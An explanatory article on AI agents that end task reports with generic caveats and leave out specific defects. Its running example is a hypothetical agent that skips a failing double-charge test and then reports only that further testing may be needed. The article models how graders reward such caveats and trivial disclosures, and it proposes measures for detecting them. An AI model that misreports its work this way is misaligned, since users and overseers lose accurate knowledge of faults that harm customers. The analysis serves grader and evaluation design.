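# Generic caveats in place of specific disclosure in AI agents' reports

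## What makes a caveat generic

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools to do things like edit files and run code. When it stops, it writes a final report telling the user what it did and what remains wrong. Many developers train their agents to disclose problems in this report. A generic caveat is a warning that would fit most other tasks equally well, whatever happened in this one. "May need further testing" is a common example. A specific disclosure names a particular problem in this task, so that the reader can check it or act on it. A grader (the person, program or model that scores the agent's output) will accept either if it checks only whether the report states some limitation.

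### How an agent works, and what its user sees

A language model on its own only produces text. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, explains how that text becomes action (OpenAI, 2025). The model writes a message to a tool, such as a command to run a program. Software outside the model runs the command and adds the output to the conversation. The model reads the updated conversation and writes its next message, and the loop continues until the model marks a message as the end of its turn. The task record is the full log of actions, tool outputs and reasoning.

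According to OpenAI, users typically see only their own messages, the model's replies and, in some cases, the messages to and from tools. Some models also reason in a hidden chain of thought before they answer, and the company shows users and developers at most a summary of it. Even when a product lets users open the whole record, reading it takes much of the time that delegating the task was supposed to save. As a result, users often read only the final report.

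The model may also have lost part of the record. ChatGPT truncates a conversation that grows too long for the model to process, and the user may not know which parts the model can still see. An agent that writes its report after truncation could be vague because it can no longer see the details. The reader cannot tell from the report alone whether the agent lacked the details or left them out.

### One change to a payment function

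In a hypothetical case, an online shop asks an agent to make its card-charging function retry when a request to the card processor fails. The agent writes the code and runs the project's tests, but one fails. That test simulates a connection that drops after the processor takes the payment but before its reply arrives. The code cannot distinguish this from a request that never reached the processor, so it retries and charges the customer twice. The agent tries a fix that does not work, then marks the test to be skipped. The remaining tests pass.

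Here are two reports that the agent could write.

> **Report A.** I added retry logic to the payment function. Further testing may be needed before production.

> **Report B.** I added retry logic to the payment function. I skipped one failing test, which checks that a card isn't charged twice. It fails when the processor takes a payment but its reply times out, because the retry then charges the card again. Customers could pay twice until someone fixes this.

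The code does need further testing, and every sentence of report A is true. But an engineer who reads the report does not learn that a test failed, that the agent switched it off, or that customers' money is at risk. The one test that would expose the fault no longer runs, so if the engineer heeds the warning and reruns the tests, they will all pass and the engineer will become more confident in broken code.

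Report A may not even raise the engineer's level of doubt. Say that one such change in ten hides a serious fault, and that the agent ends eight reports in ten with the sentence about further testing, whether or not there is a fault. Bayes' rule gives the odds of a fault after reading the sentence:

odds after = odds before × P(sentence | fault) / P(sentence | no fault)

The fraction is 0.8/0.8, or 1, so the odds stay at one to nine. If the agent wrote the sentence after 80% of faulty changes and 20% of sound ones, the odds would rise to four to nine, a probability of about 31%. The engineer would have good reason to worry but still would not know where to look.

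### Fit to other tasks, not hedging words

The caveat in report A is generic because it would also fit reports on unrelated tasks. An agent that had corrected a date format or built a sales dashboard could end its report with the same sentence, and nobody would find it odd. The warning about double charges in report B would make no sense in a report on the dashboard. A later section describes several measures, including the swap test, which counts how often a caveat still fits when it is moved to another report.

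Hedging words are a poor guide to whether a caveat is generic. "The retry might charge a card twice if the reply times out" is specific despite its hedge, while "No software is free of bugs" has no hedge and applies to all software. Removing every "may" and "might" from agents' reports would make them sound surer without making them more informative, and would remove hedges that record real doubt.

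The definition also needs the clause "whatever happened in this one", because a caveat can be about a specific subject and still be generic. An agent that works only on payment code might end every report with "check that retries cannot charge a card twice". If it writes this after sound and faulty work alike, the caveat is boilerplate for payment code, and an engineer who has read it thirty times will probably skip it the next time. How generic a caveat is therefore depends on which tasks one compares, and it is a matter of degree. "Review the error handling in the payment path" is somewhere in the middle, because it narrows the search to a few files without stating that anything there is wrong.

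### Four things that resemble a generic caveat

An agent that does not know whether something is wrong can still make a specific disclosure by naming the point it is unsure about. For example, it might write, "I could not find out whether the processor ignores repeated requests, because its documentation does not cover this." The agent has not claimed that anything is wrong, but the engineer can settle the question with one email to the processor. The "may" in report A is not about any particular point, and the agent had little reason to be uncertain, since the failed test was in its own task record.

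An engineer who reads report A learns no more about the double charge than if the agent had stopped after "I added retry logic to the payment function". But a reviewer who searches for reports with no stated limitations will find the shorter report and miss report A, because report A contains a caveat. And once customers complain, the agent's vendor can cite that caveat as a warning.

**A false claim of success.** Anyone can refute "All tests ran and passed" by checking the task record, but nobody can refute report A. The distinction isn't entirely clean, because after the skip "no tests failed in the final run" would also be true. In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu describes a related pattern from training such agents. The agent reasons about which tests the evaluation will probably run, writes a couple of easy ones, and declares the task done as soon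 as they pass. It doesn't rewrite existing tests or tamper with the reward, so it doesn't trigger checks for cheating. A user who hears that the tests pass will believe the work is finished. Report A doesn't encourage that belief, so it is less misleading, but it is no more useful for finding the fault.

A standard warning can still be useful to a reader who does not know it. "Payments in the test environment never reach a bank, so a passing test does not show how a real bank will respond" applies to every payment task at the shop, and would count as generic if judged by that alone. It is new to an engineer in their first week, though, and could change what they do next. It becomes less useful once that engineer has seen it. "Further testing may be needed before production" is not useful in this way, because people who deploy software already know it. Even a useful standard warning is no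 substitute for telling the reader that the agent skipped a test.

### What developers ask for

OpenAI replaced its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* links the revision to models that take more consequential actions and so need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The new text is built around five values, including honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. What the model does includes skipping a test. Under a new section on human oversight, the model should make errors and risks visible, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, adds that the model must keep its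 actions legible and flag any evidence of compromised oversight.

Report A meets part of this. It is truthful, but it makes no error visible. The October 2025 edition has much the same distinction. OpenAI's list of ways to reduce the impact of a model's execution errors included both expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. Report A loosely expresses uncertainty, but it gives the engineer no information to base a decision on. In that edition, OpenAI also told the model to be explicit when it could not fulfil an instruction, which seems to cover a retry function that the agent could not get to work safely.

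Some of these norms leave room for generic wording. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the company added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026. But a statement about the model's limits, such as "I can make mistakes", is true on every task and doesn't identify the defects in a particular piece of work. Users can also switch off some disclosure. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI moved the principle "Control and communicate side effects" from the root level, which no user can override, to the user level, where an explicit instruction can. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so do not teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A report that is true throughout but omits the one fact the reader needs would be a better example than most.

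Anthropic's counterpart, *Claude's Constitution*, describes the character that the company wants its Claude models to have. Askell and Carlsmith ask for honesty and substantive help, and reject "hedge-everything" help. They generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, partly because of how training on a rule might generalize. If Claude were trained always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when this did not serve the person, it might generalize to being an entity that "cares more about covering myself than meeting the needs of the person". A rule to always state a limitation is similar, but the parallel is suggestive at best, because Askell and Carlsmith offer the point as Anthropic's present understanding of how training generalizes, and their example is emotional advice, not reports on code.

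They also grant that rule violations are easier to identify, whereas judgment is harder to predict and evaluate. In a final report, anyone can see that a caveat is missing, but only someone who knows what happened in the task can see that a caveat is useless.

Neither company claims that its models already behave as the documents describe. Cornelißen quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude's behavior might not always reflect the constitution's ideals.

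### From a score to a habit of writing

Written norms affect an agent largely through training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring output becomes more likely. A program can score whether code runs. For qualities that are harder to compute, such as the clarity of a report, developers can write a rubric, which is a list of criteria, and have another model apply it. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the reward for a response y to a task x as a weighted sum:

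r(x, y) = w₁ · s(c₁, x, y) + … + w_K · s(c_K, x, y)

Each c is a criterion, s is the score on it, and w is its weight. For the payment task, a developer might put a weight of 0.7 on working retries, 0.2 on readable code and 0.1 on "the report states limitations". Whoever applies the rubric has to decide whether the last criterion means that the report states some limitation or that it states the limitations of this particular work. Shan and Shao stress that rubrics are written in natural language and their ambiguity affects training, and that yes-or-no checklists are easy to add up but coarse.

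The training algorithm typically maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the model that training started with:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

π is the trained model's probabilities over possible outputs, and π_ref is the starting model's. KL measures how far apart the two are, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. If training reached the exact optimum, the probability of each output would be its starting probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so the probabilities sum to one. Two outputs with equal rewards would therefore keep their starting ratio. If the starting model wrote reports like A five times as often as reports like B, and the grader scored both alike, the ratio would still be five to one. Real training stops short of the optimum and learns from samples, so the ratio can change. But the reward doesn't favor report B, and if the detail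 in report B loses points elsewhere, training favors report A.

A model need not intend to evade disclosure to write generic caveats. Fu cites a distinction drawn by OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research. In what they call reward seeking, a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can also exploit a grader through a learned shortcut, without reasoning about the grader. The habit of ending on a warning could arise either way.

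A model's reasoning sometimes shows why it added a caveat. *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* describes a model that, during reinforcement learning, sometimes considered how its actions might shape the behavior of future models. In one group of examples, the model added warnings or disclosures "with training in mind". Such a warning may still be specific and useful, but it was not written only for the user.

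## Theory: when a grader pays for warnings that say nothing

The kind of report that training favors depends on how the grader scores each kind. A small payoff model can illustrate this. Its numbers are made up, and the model does not come from a published paper.

### A defect the agent knows about

Suppose an agent has finished a task and knows its work has a serious defect, like the double charge in the payment function. A report that states no limitations gets no extra reward, so its payoff is zero.

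A generic caveat earns mention credit, m, which is the reward for including some limitation. With probability t, the grader recognizes the caveat as generic and deducts a penalty, g. On average the caveat pays:

m − gt

A specific disclosure also earns m. With probability q, the grader verifies it and adds a bonus, v. But the grader now knows about the defect and marks the work down, which costs the agent L:

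m + vq − L

The mention credit is the same in both cases, so the specific disclosure pays more only if

vq + gt > L

Suppose L = 0.4, q = 0.8 and v = 0.3. The expected bonus is 0.24, which leaves 0.16 of the loss uncovered. If the grader spots half of all generic caveats (t = 0.5), the penalty g must exceed 0.32 to make up the difference. A grader that only checks whether a caveat is present gives no bonus or penalty, so the generic caveat scores higher by the full 0.4. A later section covers a formal proof that non-commitment is optimal under this kind of surface reward.

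L is usually smaller than the full deduction for the defect, because the grader might have found the defect anyway. Suppose the grader deducts 0.5 for a double charge and would find one in five unaided. The agent then loses 0.1 on average by hiding the fault and 0.5 by disclosing it, so L is 0.4, as in the example. If the grader found four in five unaided, L would fall to 0.1, and the bonus would cover that without any penalty. A grader that finds more faults therefore reduces what the agent loses by reporting honestly, even if it reads the reports no more carefully.

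The penalty works only if the grader can tell the two kinds of statement apart. If it mistakes one specific disclosure in ten for a generic caveat, g must exceed 0.4 instead of 0.32. If it flags both kinds equally often, no penalty is large enough.

A report that gets a slightly higher reward will not necessarily become the usual one, either. At the optimum of the training formula in the previous section, the ratio between the probabilities of two outputs shifts from its starting value by a factor of exp(difference in reward / β), where β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting behavior. With g at 0.5, the specific disclosure gets 0.09 more reward. If β is 0.1, the factor is about 2.5, so a model that began by writing five generic caveats for each specific disclosure would still write about two for each. For the model to write both equally often, the penalty would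 have to be about 0.64.

The agent can also say nothing. In the example, a specific disclosure earns m − 0.16, so it scores higher than silence only if m is above 0.16. The rubric for the payment task gave stated limitations a weight of 0.1. With m at 0.1, any penalty above 0.2 would stop the generic caveats, but the agent would score highest by not mentioning the defect.

### Work with nothing wrong

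When the work is sound, the agent has no defect to name. It can stay silent and gain nothing, or add a generic caveat and gain m − gt. The caveat therefore raises its score when gt is less than m. If m is 0.2 and t is 0.5, the penalty g must be above 0.4 to deter the caveat.

This is higher than the 0.32 penalty that is enough to favor specific disclosure of a real defect. With a penalty of 0.36, the agent would name the defect in faulty work and attach a generic caveat to sound work. A reader who understood the incentives would then take "further testing may be needed" as a sign that the work is sound.

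Raising the penalty removes these false alarms but doesn't tell the reader of a sound report how thoroughly the agent looked. A better scheme gives the mention credit for an account of what the agent did and did not check. The agent might write, "All the tests passed, including the one for dropped connections. I did not try the live processor." This earns 0.2 and loses nothing, because it reveals no defect. With any penalty for false alarms, it scores higher than the generic caveat. The grader has to compare the account with the task record, because otherwise the agent could earn the credit by describing tests it never ran.

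### A true disclosure of something trivial

An agent can satisfy all these rules and still hide the double charge. Suppose its report on the payment function ends, "The retry always waits two seconds between attempts, so you may want to make the delay configurable." This is true, an engineer can verify it in the code, and it would make no sense in a report on a sales dashboard. Hardly any grader would mark the work down for this caveat, so the loss from including it, ℓ, is very small, say 0.02. With m at 0.2 and g at 0.5, the possible reports score as follows.

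| Report on the faulty payment function | Payoff | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| No limitation stated | 0 | 0 |
| Generic caveat | m − gt | −0.05 |
| Specific disclosure of the double charge | m + vq − L | 0.04 |
| Specific disclosure of the fixed delay only | m + vq − ℓ | 0.42 |

The trivial disclosure scores higher than the serious one by L − ℓ, or 0.38. Neither the bonus nor the penalty for generic caveats appears in that difference, so raising them does not shrink it. The user may also be worse off than with a generic caveat, because an engineer who sees that the agent reported even a two-second delay will probably assume that it found nothing worse.

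To close the gap, the grader could penalize omissions. If it finds the hidden defect half the time, the penalty for not reporting it must exceed 0.76. The grader could instead give a larger bonus for disclosing serious defects, but the bonus would have to rise from 0.3 to more than 0.775. With a bonus that large, the agent could expect at least 0.62 for disclosing a defect that loses it 0.5. If an account of its checks earned only the 0.2, the agent would earn more by leaving the defect in and reporting it than by delivering sound code with that account.

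Another approach is to score the disclosure separately from the work, which makes L zero. OpenAI's argument that confessing can be the easiest path to reward, which a later section covers, is about this kind of reward. But even with L at zero, the agent would earn no more for naming the double charge than for naming the delay, so the reward still has to depend on which defect the agent names.

*Strategic argumentation* (Dziuda, 2011) models similar behavior in economic theory, using an expert who can prove each argument but cannot prove having disclosed everything. In every equilibrium (a situation in which neither side would gain by changing only its own behavior), a biased expert gives some arguments against the option they favor. These concessions do not sway the decision maker. According to a working-paper version, the biased expert also exaggerates more when the decision maker expects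 honesty. If the same holds for agents, a grader that treats a minor admission as a sign of candor encourages larger omissions.

What the grader checks also matters. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) study a listener who can check at most one of two facts and chooses which one after hearing the speaker. A grader that always uses its one check on something the agent mentioned will confirm the two-second delay and never look at the skipped test.

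### Cheap talk and babbling

Economists have studied similar problems since the early 1980s, mostly with sellers and buyers in mind. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most of this theory into models of verifiable disclosure, where the informed party can withhold facts but cannot lie, and models of cheap talk, where it can say anything without a direct penalty.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) laid the foundations for the theory of cheap talk. In its model, a sender who knows something that a receiver does not sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range the truth is in. The message is more informative when the two parties want similar things. Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected mistakes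 in the proof and found that the theorem still holds.

To see where the ranges come from, suppose a defect's severity is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The user wants to do an amount of review equal to the severity, and the agent would prefer 0.1 less. Each loses the square of the difference between the actual amount of review and the amount they want. Exact figures would not work, because the agent would understate them, the user would correct for that, and the agent would then understate them further.

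Two words can still carry information. Suppose the agent writes "minor" when the severity is below 0.7 and "serious" when it is above. The user responds to each word with an amount of review equal to the average severity it covers, which is 0.35 for "minor" and 0.85 for "serious". At 0.7 the agent would like 0.6 units of review, which is equally far from both responses, so it has no reason to move the boundary. If the agent wants b less review than the user, the boundary is at 0.5 + 2b. Once b reaches 0.25, the boundary reaches 1 and the agent writes "minor" about everything.

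Game theorists use "babbling" to mean sending a message that does not depend on the facts. *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, describes two extreme cases. If the sender and receiver want exactly the same thing, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, every equilibrium gives both sides the same payoffs as babbling.

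"Further testing may be needed" is babbling if the agent writes it after both sound and faulty work, and a user who knows this will ignore it. But a babbling sender in a cheap talk model has no particular reason to speak, since the words bring no reward in themselves and don't change what the receiver does. Mention credit gives the agent a reason, because the grader awards m for the words whether or not any user acts on them. The agent can therefore keep writing a caveat long after its users have stopped reading it.

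### Unraveling, and the suspicious reader it needs

When the receiver can verify facts, theory allows a much better outcome. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller whose box can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and may be vague about the number but may not lie. If the seller states no number, a buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have gained by saying "at least three". Likewise, "at least six" must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed seven. The seller foresees this and states the true number.

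Economists call this unraveling. Sellers with the best goods disclose their quality, which makes buyers think less of those who stay silent. The next best sellers then disclose too, and this continues until only the worst have nothing to gain from disclosing. Grossman points out that the buyer needs no experience with the seller for this to happen. The buyer only has to reason about who would gain from being vague.

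Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a more general version. A salesman holds several pieces of data about a product and can make his report as precise or as vague as he likes, provided it is true. In equilibrium he hides nothing that matters to the buyer. He can always disclose everything, so he will be vague only if he does at least as well that way. But a rational buyer's estimates are right on average, so if vague reports made some products look better than they are, they would make others look worse. Whoever sold those would switch to full disclosure, so in equilibrium no seller gains by being vague.

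Milgrom's game also has a babbling equilibrium, in which the salesman is always vague and the buyer ignores every report. Milgrom dismisses it as unnatural because no sensible buyer would ignore precise facts that bear on the purchase. But a user can sensibly ignore a caveat like "further testing may be needed", because it contains no precise facts.

Unraveling would require a grader to treat a vague report as if it hid the worst defect its wording allows. In the payoff model, such a grader catches every generic caveat and deducts as much as it would for the worst defect, say 0.4. An agent with a smaller defect then loses 0.4 by being vague but only, say, 0.1 by being specific, so it names the defect. An agent with the worst defect loses 0.4 either way, so even a small bonus for specificity would make it disclose.

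A credulous grader prevents the first step because it takes the generic caveat as a sign of a careful worker and rewards it with m. An agent with a small defect won't be mistaken for one with a large defect, so it has no reason to set itself apart by disclosing the defect, and agents with larger defects can use the same caveat to hide theirs. This happens even if every fact is checkable, the agent never lies, and disclosure takes no effort.

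Milgrom's and Grossman's arguments also depend on verification. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague for a patient to verify easily. Generic caveats have the same problem because nobody can refute them.

When a quality is too hard to prove, Grossman turns to warranties. A lawyer who cannot demonstrate skill can still offer to charge much less if they lose the case. Similarly, a grader could wait for a later event, such as the result of a hidden test, and take back reward for any defect the agent's report left out. In the model, this is a penalty for omission, and it discourages both generic caveats and trivial disclosures.

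A second informant might help a grader that is not suspicious enough. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) find that competing informants can reduce the decision maker's need for sophistication if the informants' interests are sufficiently opposed. A second model rewarded for finding what the first left out would have opposed interests, but one that also gains when the work looks good would not.

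### When assuming the worst is a mistake

A grader can't safely treat every vague report as an admission of a defect, because the agent may not know whether there is one. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), in its literature review, attributes full unraveling to costless disclosure by a sender whom everyone knows to be informed. If the receiver is unsure whether the sender knows anything, it can't tell a sender who is withholding information from one who has none.

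*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose product tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, and buyers cannot tell whether a silent seller got a bad result or an inconclusive one.

Suppose that 10 of an agent's 100 coding tasks end with a serious fault. The agent correctly concludes that 72 results are sound and 8 are faulty, and it is unsure about the other 20, 2 of which are faulty. It reports the 72 sound results plainly and puts a generic caveat on the other 28, which include all 10 faults. The chance of a fault after a caveat is then about 36%, well above the overall rate of 10%, but a grader that treated every caveat as a sign of a fault would be wrong about 18 of the 28. Heavy penalties for caveats would therefore fall mostly on agents that really were unsure.

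Graders of agents have an advantage over Grossman's buyers. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) reviews models in which unraveling fails because the sender's amount of evidence is uncertain and the sender cannot prove that it has no more. A task record partly resolves this uncertainty. If it contains the failed test, the agent had the evidence and the grader can treat the vague report harshly. If it contains no sign of the problem, the grader can fairly fault the agent for not looking. The case is harder when an agent has lost part of a long record, as in the previous section, because the full log would contain evidence that the agent could no longer see when it wrote the report.

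Disclosure can also have drawbacks apart from the news it contains. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that small costs need not prevent company managers from disclosing fully to investors. Full disclosure breaks down only when some managers would do worse by bearing the cost of disclosure than by letting investors assume the worst. For an agent, the drawback might be a lower score for brevity. If a grader deducts 0.4 for vagueness and would deduct 0.35 for the agent's defect, the agent saves 0.05 by naming the defect. But if the extra sentences lose it 0.06 for length, it will stay vague. Agents with nearly the worst defects are the first to stop disclosing, and users need their disclosures most.

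A grader that can only pass or fail a report may reward generic caveats even if it reasons well. Unraveling requires that each slightly better seller gain by standing out, and *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) notes that this can fail when the receiver has only a few possible actions. Suppose a task's defect severity is equally likely to be 0 (no defect), 0.5 or 1, and the grader passes any report whose expected severity is at most 0.5. If every agent writes the same caveat, each report has an expected severity of exactly 0.5, so they all pass. Agents with sound work could prove it, but they would gain nothing because they already pass, whereas a graded scale would give them a reason to do so.

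### Vague but true

Many statements fall between a generic caveat and a full disclosure. They are true and about this task, but they still make the work sound better than it is. For example, an agent could report that "the tests pass apart from some edge cases around timeouts". The double charge is an edge case around timeouts, but few engineers would guess it from that sentence.

Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021), in *Spin Doctors*, compare this to a college that ranks tenth and calls itself a top-ten college. In their model, the sender has a quality from 0 to 5, each value equally likely, and wants the receiver to guess as high as possible. The sender may state any range that contains the true value. With a quality of 2, the best message is "2 to 5". A skeptical receiver guesses 2, the bottom of the range. A naive receiver guesses the midpoint, 3.5, which is higher than the 2.5 they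 would guess if the sender were silent. This kind of vagueness therefore helps the sender more than silence does, but it works only on naive receivers.

One response is to require the sender to give the exact value or say nothing. If all receivers are naive and guess 2.5 after silence, senders with low values (0, 1 or 2) say nothing and the rest disclose. Even so, the receivers' average squared error falls from about 2.3 to 1.5.

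Skeptical receivers lose a little, because they could decode a range perfectly but cannot tell the silent senders apart. Deversi and colleagues prove that the gain outweighs this loss whatever the share of naive receivers. Their laboratory results, described in a later section, largely fit the model.

This model comes from *Simple versus rich language in disclosure games* (Hagenbach and Koessler, 2017), which also allows for senders who may not know the facts. The paper finds that letting senders state ranges benefits informed senders and strategic receivers but harms naive receivers and uninformed senders. For agents, this suggests that the right rule depends on the reader. A grader that always assumes the worst case the wording allows can accept "some edge cases around timeouts" and mark it accordingly. A grader that takes the phrase at face value should require the name of the test and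 what happens when it fails. It should also penalize silence, or the agents with the worst defects will leave them out.

More checking does not always make reports more precise. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) models a sender who chooses what information to give a group of receivers, each of whom can verify it with some effort. When verification gets easier, the sender does best by being less informative, because strong claims attract scrutiny.

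The payoff model gives the opposite result because more checking raises q, which raises the expected bonus. But this assumes specific disclosures are always correct. Suppose one in five contains a mistake, and the grader deducts 0.3 when it finds one instead of adding 0.3. The expected return on being specific falls from 0.24 to 0.144, and g must exceed 0.51 instead of 0.32. If the grader deducts 1.5 for a mistake, the return is negative, so more checking makes vagueness more attractive.

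## Ways to measure what a caveat tells the reader

Every bonus and penalty in the payoff model depends on a grader that can tell an informative caveat from an empty one. An auditor who has old reports and knows which tasks went wrong can measure the difference with simple counts. Without that knowledge, the auditor has to compare texts with each other, which takes less work but is easier to fool.

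### Likelihood ratio and mutual information

The likelihood ratio, which is used in Bayes' rule, is the rate at which caveats appear on faulty work divided by the rate at which they appear on sound work. To calculate it, the auditor checks a set of finished tasks for defects and counts how many faulty and sound tasks have a caveat. Suppose 300 of 1,000 tasks have a defect, and the agent put a caveat on 240 of these and on 35 of the 700 sound ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.05, or 16. A caveat raises the probability of a defect from 30% to 240/275, or about 87%, and the absence of one lowers it to 60/725, or about 8%.

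Mutual information combines both effects in one number. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about one thing from learning another, and its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Benish (2020), in *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing*, applies it to medical tests. The same formulas work for reports if a defect takes the place of the disease and a caveat takes the place of the test result. The uncertainty about an event with probability p is

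H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For the agent above, the calculation is:

- Before reading the report: H(0.30) = 0.881 bits
- After a caveat: H(0.873) = 0.550 bits
- After no caveat: H(0.083) = 0.412 bits
- Average after reading: 0.275 × 0.550 + 0.725 × 0.412 = 0.450 bits
- Mutual information: 0.881 − 0.450 = 0.431 bits

The caveat therefore removes about half of the reader's uncertainty. If the agent put a caveat on every report, the probability of a defect after reading one would still be 30% and the uncertainty would still be 0.881 bits, so the caveat would provide 0 bits of information.

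Benish points out that mutual information depends on how common the disease is. If only 5% of tasks had defects, the same agent's caveats would carry about 0.12 bits, although the likelihood ratio would still be 16. An auditor comparing two agents should therefore test them on the same tasks.

So far the calculation counts only whether a caveat is present, so "Further testing may be needed" would also score 0.43 bits if the agent happened to write it on the right tasks. To give credit for content, the auditor can treat each type of defect as a separate possibility. If the defects are split equally among four types, the total uncertainty rises to 1.48 bits, and the stock sentence still removes only 0.43 bits. Caveats on the same tasks that correctly name the type of defect remove 0.91 bits.

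Mutual information has no sign, so it doesn't show whether caveats are more common on faulty tasks or on sound ones. If an agent puts caveats on 5% of faulty tasks and 80% of sound ones, they carry about 0.39 bits, nearly as much as the good agent's caveats, but a reader who takes them at face value will worry about the wrong tasks. The likelihood ratio does show the direction. Here it is 1/16, and any value below 1 means that caveats are more common on sound tasks.

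Varied wording can also inflate the result. Suppose the agent never writes the same caveat twice, and the auditor counts each distinct sentence as a separate message. Each sentence then occurs with only one outcome, so in the sample it seems to predict perfectly whether the work was faulty. The auditor would calculate the full 0.88 bits even if the agent had picked its caveats at random. To avoid this, the auditor should sort the caveats into a few kinds before finding out which tasks went wrong.

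### The Brier score

Some agents state a probability that their work contains a serious defect. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average of (f − o)², where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if there was a defect and 0 if there wasn't. Lower scores are better. With defects in 30% of tasks, an agent that always states a 30% risk scores

0.3 × (0.3 − 1)² + 0.7 × (0.3 − 0)² = 0.147 + 0.063 = 0.21

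This agent is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 30% of the tasks to which it assigns a 30% risk have a defect. But its statement is the same on every task, so it is a generic caveat with a number in it. The problem becomes visible when the auditor splits the score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the defect rates that follow them, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between those defect rates and the overall rate. It measures how well the statements separate faulty work from sound work. Uncertainty depends only on the tasks and is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, here.

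| Stated risk of a defect | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% on every report | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 87% with a caveat, 8% without | 0 | 0.124 | 0.086 |
| 60% with a caveat, 20% without | 0.030 | 0.124 | 0.116 |

The agent in the last row states the wrong numbers but is far more useful than the one in the first. A user who reads enough of the last agent's reports can learn that "60%" means 87%, but will never learn anything from the first agent's constant 30%. Testing only for calibration will therefore miss agents that give generic caveats.

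Most reports contain no probabilities, but an auditor can still use the Brier score by giving the report to readers, asking them how likely a serious defect is, and scoring their estimates. This measures what reaches the reader, but the result also depends on how skilled the readers are.

An agent can't improve its expected Brier score by stating a probability it doesn't believe, but it can by changing the outcome it is predicting. If it leaves in a defect it could have fixed and states a risk of 100%, it gets a perfect score of 0. An agent can also score better because its tasks are easy. If only 2% of them have defects, an agent that always says "2%" scores about 0.02, well below the informative agent's 0.086 on harder work. The usual correction is to compare each agent's score with that of a constant forecast on the same tasks. The informative agent's score is 59% lower than the constant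 forecast's, while the "2%" agent's is no lower.

### The swap test

The swap test scores a caveat by the share of other, similar tasks that it fits. The auditor collects reports on, say, 21 similar tasks, separates out the caveats, and replaces the names of files and functions with neutral words such as "the module". The auditor then pairs each caveat with its own task and with the 20 others. A judge who doesn't know which pairing is the original reads each task's record and decides whether the caveat fits. Nobody needs to know which tasks went wrong to run the test.

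For the payment function, "Further testing may be needed before production" might fit 19 of the 20 other tasks, a score of 95%, while "I skipped one failing test, which checks that a card isn't charged twice" might fit none of them. The judge needs to ask a strict question, such as whether a careful engineer who knew the record of the other task would put the sentence in that task's report, because a judge who asks only whether the sentence could be true will accept nearly everything.

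In *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on a large scale. They had GPT-4 comment on 3,096 papers from *Nature* family journals and 1,709 submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference. A program then counted how many of the model's comments also appeared in an individual human reviewer's report. To test whether the comments were generic, the researchers shuffled the model's feedback between papers, keeping the *Nature* feedback within the same journal and subject category, and counted again. Generic comments would have matched human reviews of the wrong paper as often as reviews of the right one.

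| Share of GPT-4's comments that match a human reviewer's | Own paper | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* family journals | 30.85% | 0.43% |
| ICLR | 39.23% | 3.91% |

The drop is strong evidence that the matching comments were about the particular paper. About a tenth of the overlap remained in the ICLR data, perhaps because ICLR papers are more alike and draw similar complaints. But the test is weaker for comments that no human made. In the *Nature* data, 42% of GPT-4's comments matched no reviewer's, and a comment with no match before the shuffle will usually have none after it, however generic it is. Liang and colleagues also found that GPT-4 asked for experiments on more datasets about twice as often as human reviewers. When they surveyed 308 researchers about GPT-4's feedback on their own papers, only about 31% rated it at least as specific as peer reviewers' feedback. A swap test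 on agents' reports should therefore have a judge assess every caveat, including those that no reviewer shares.

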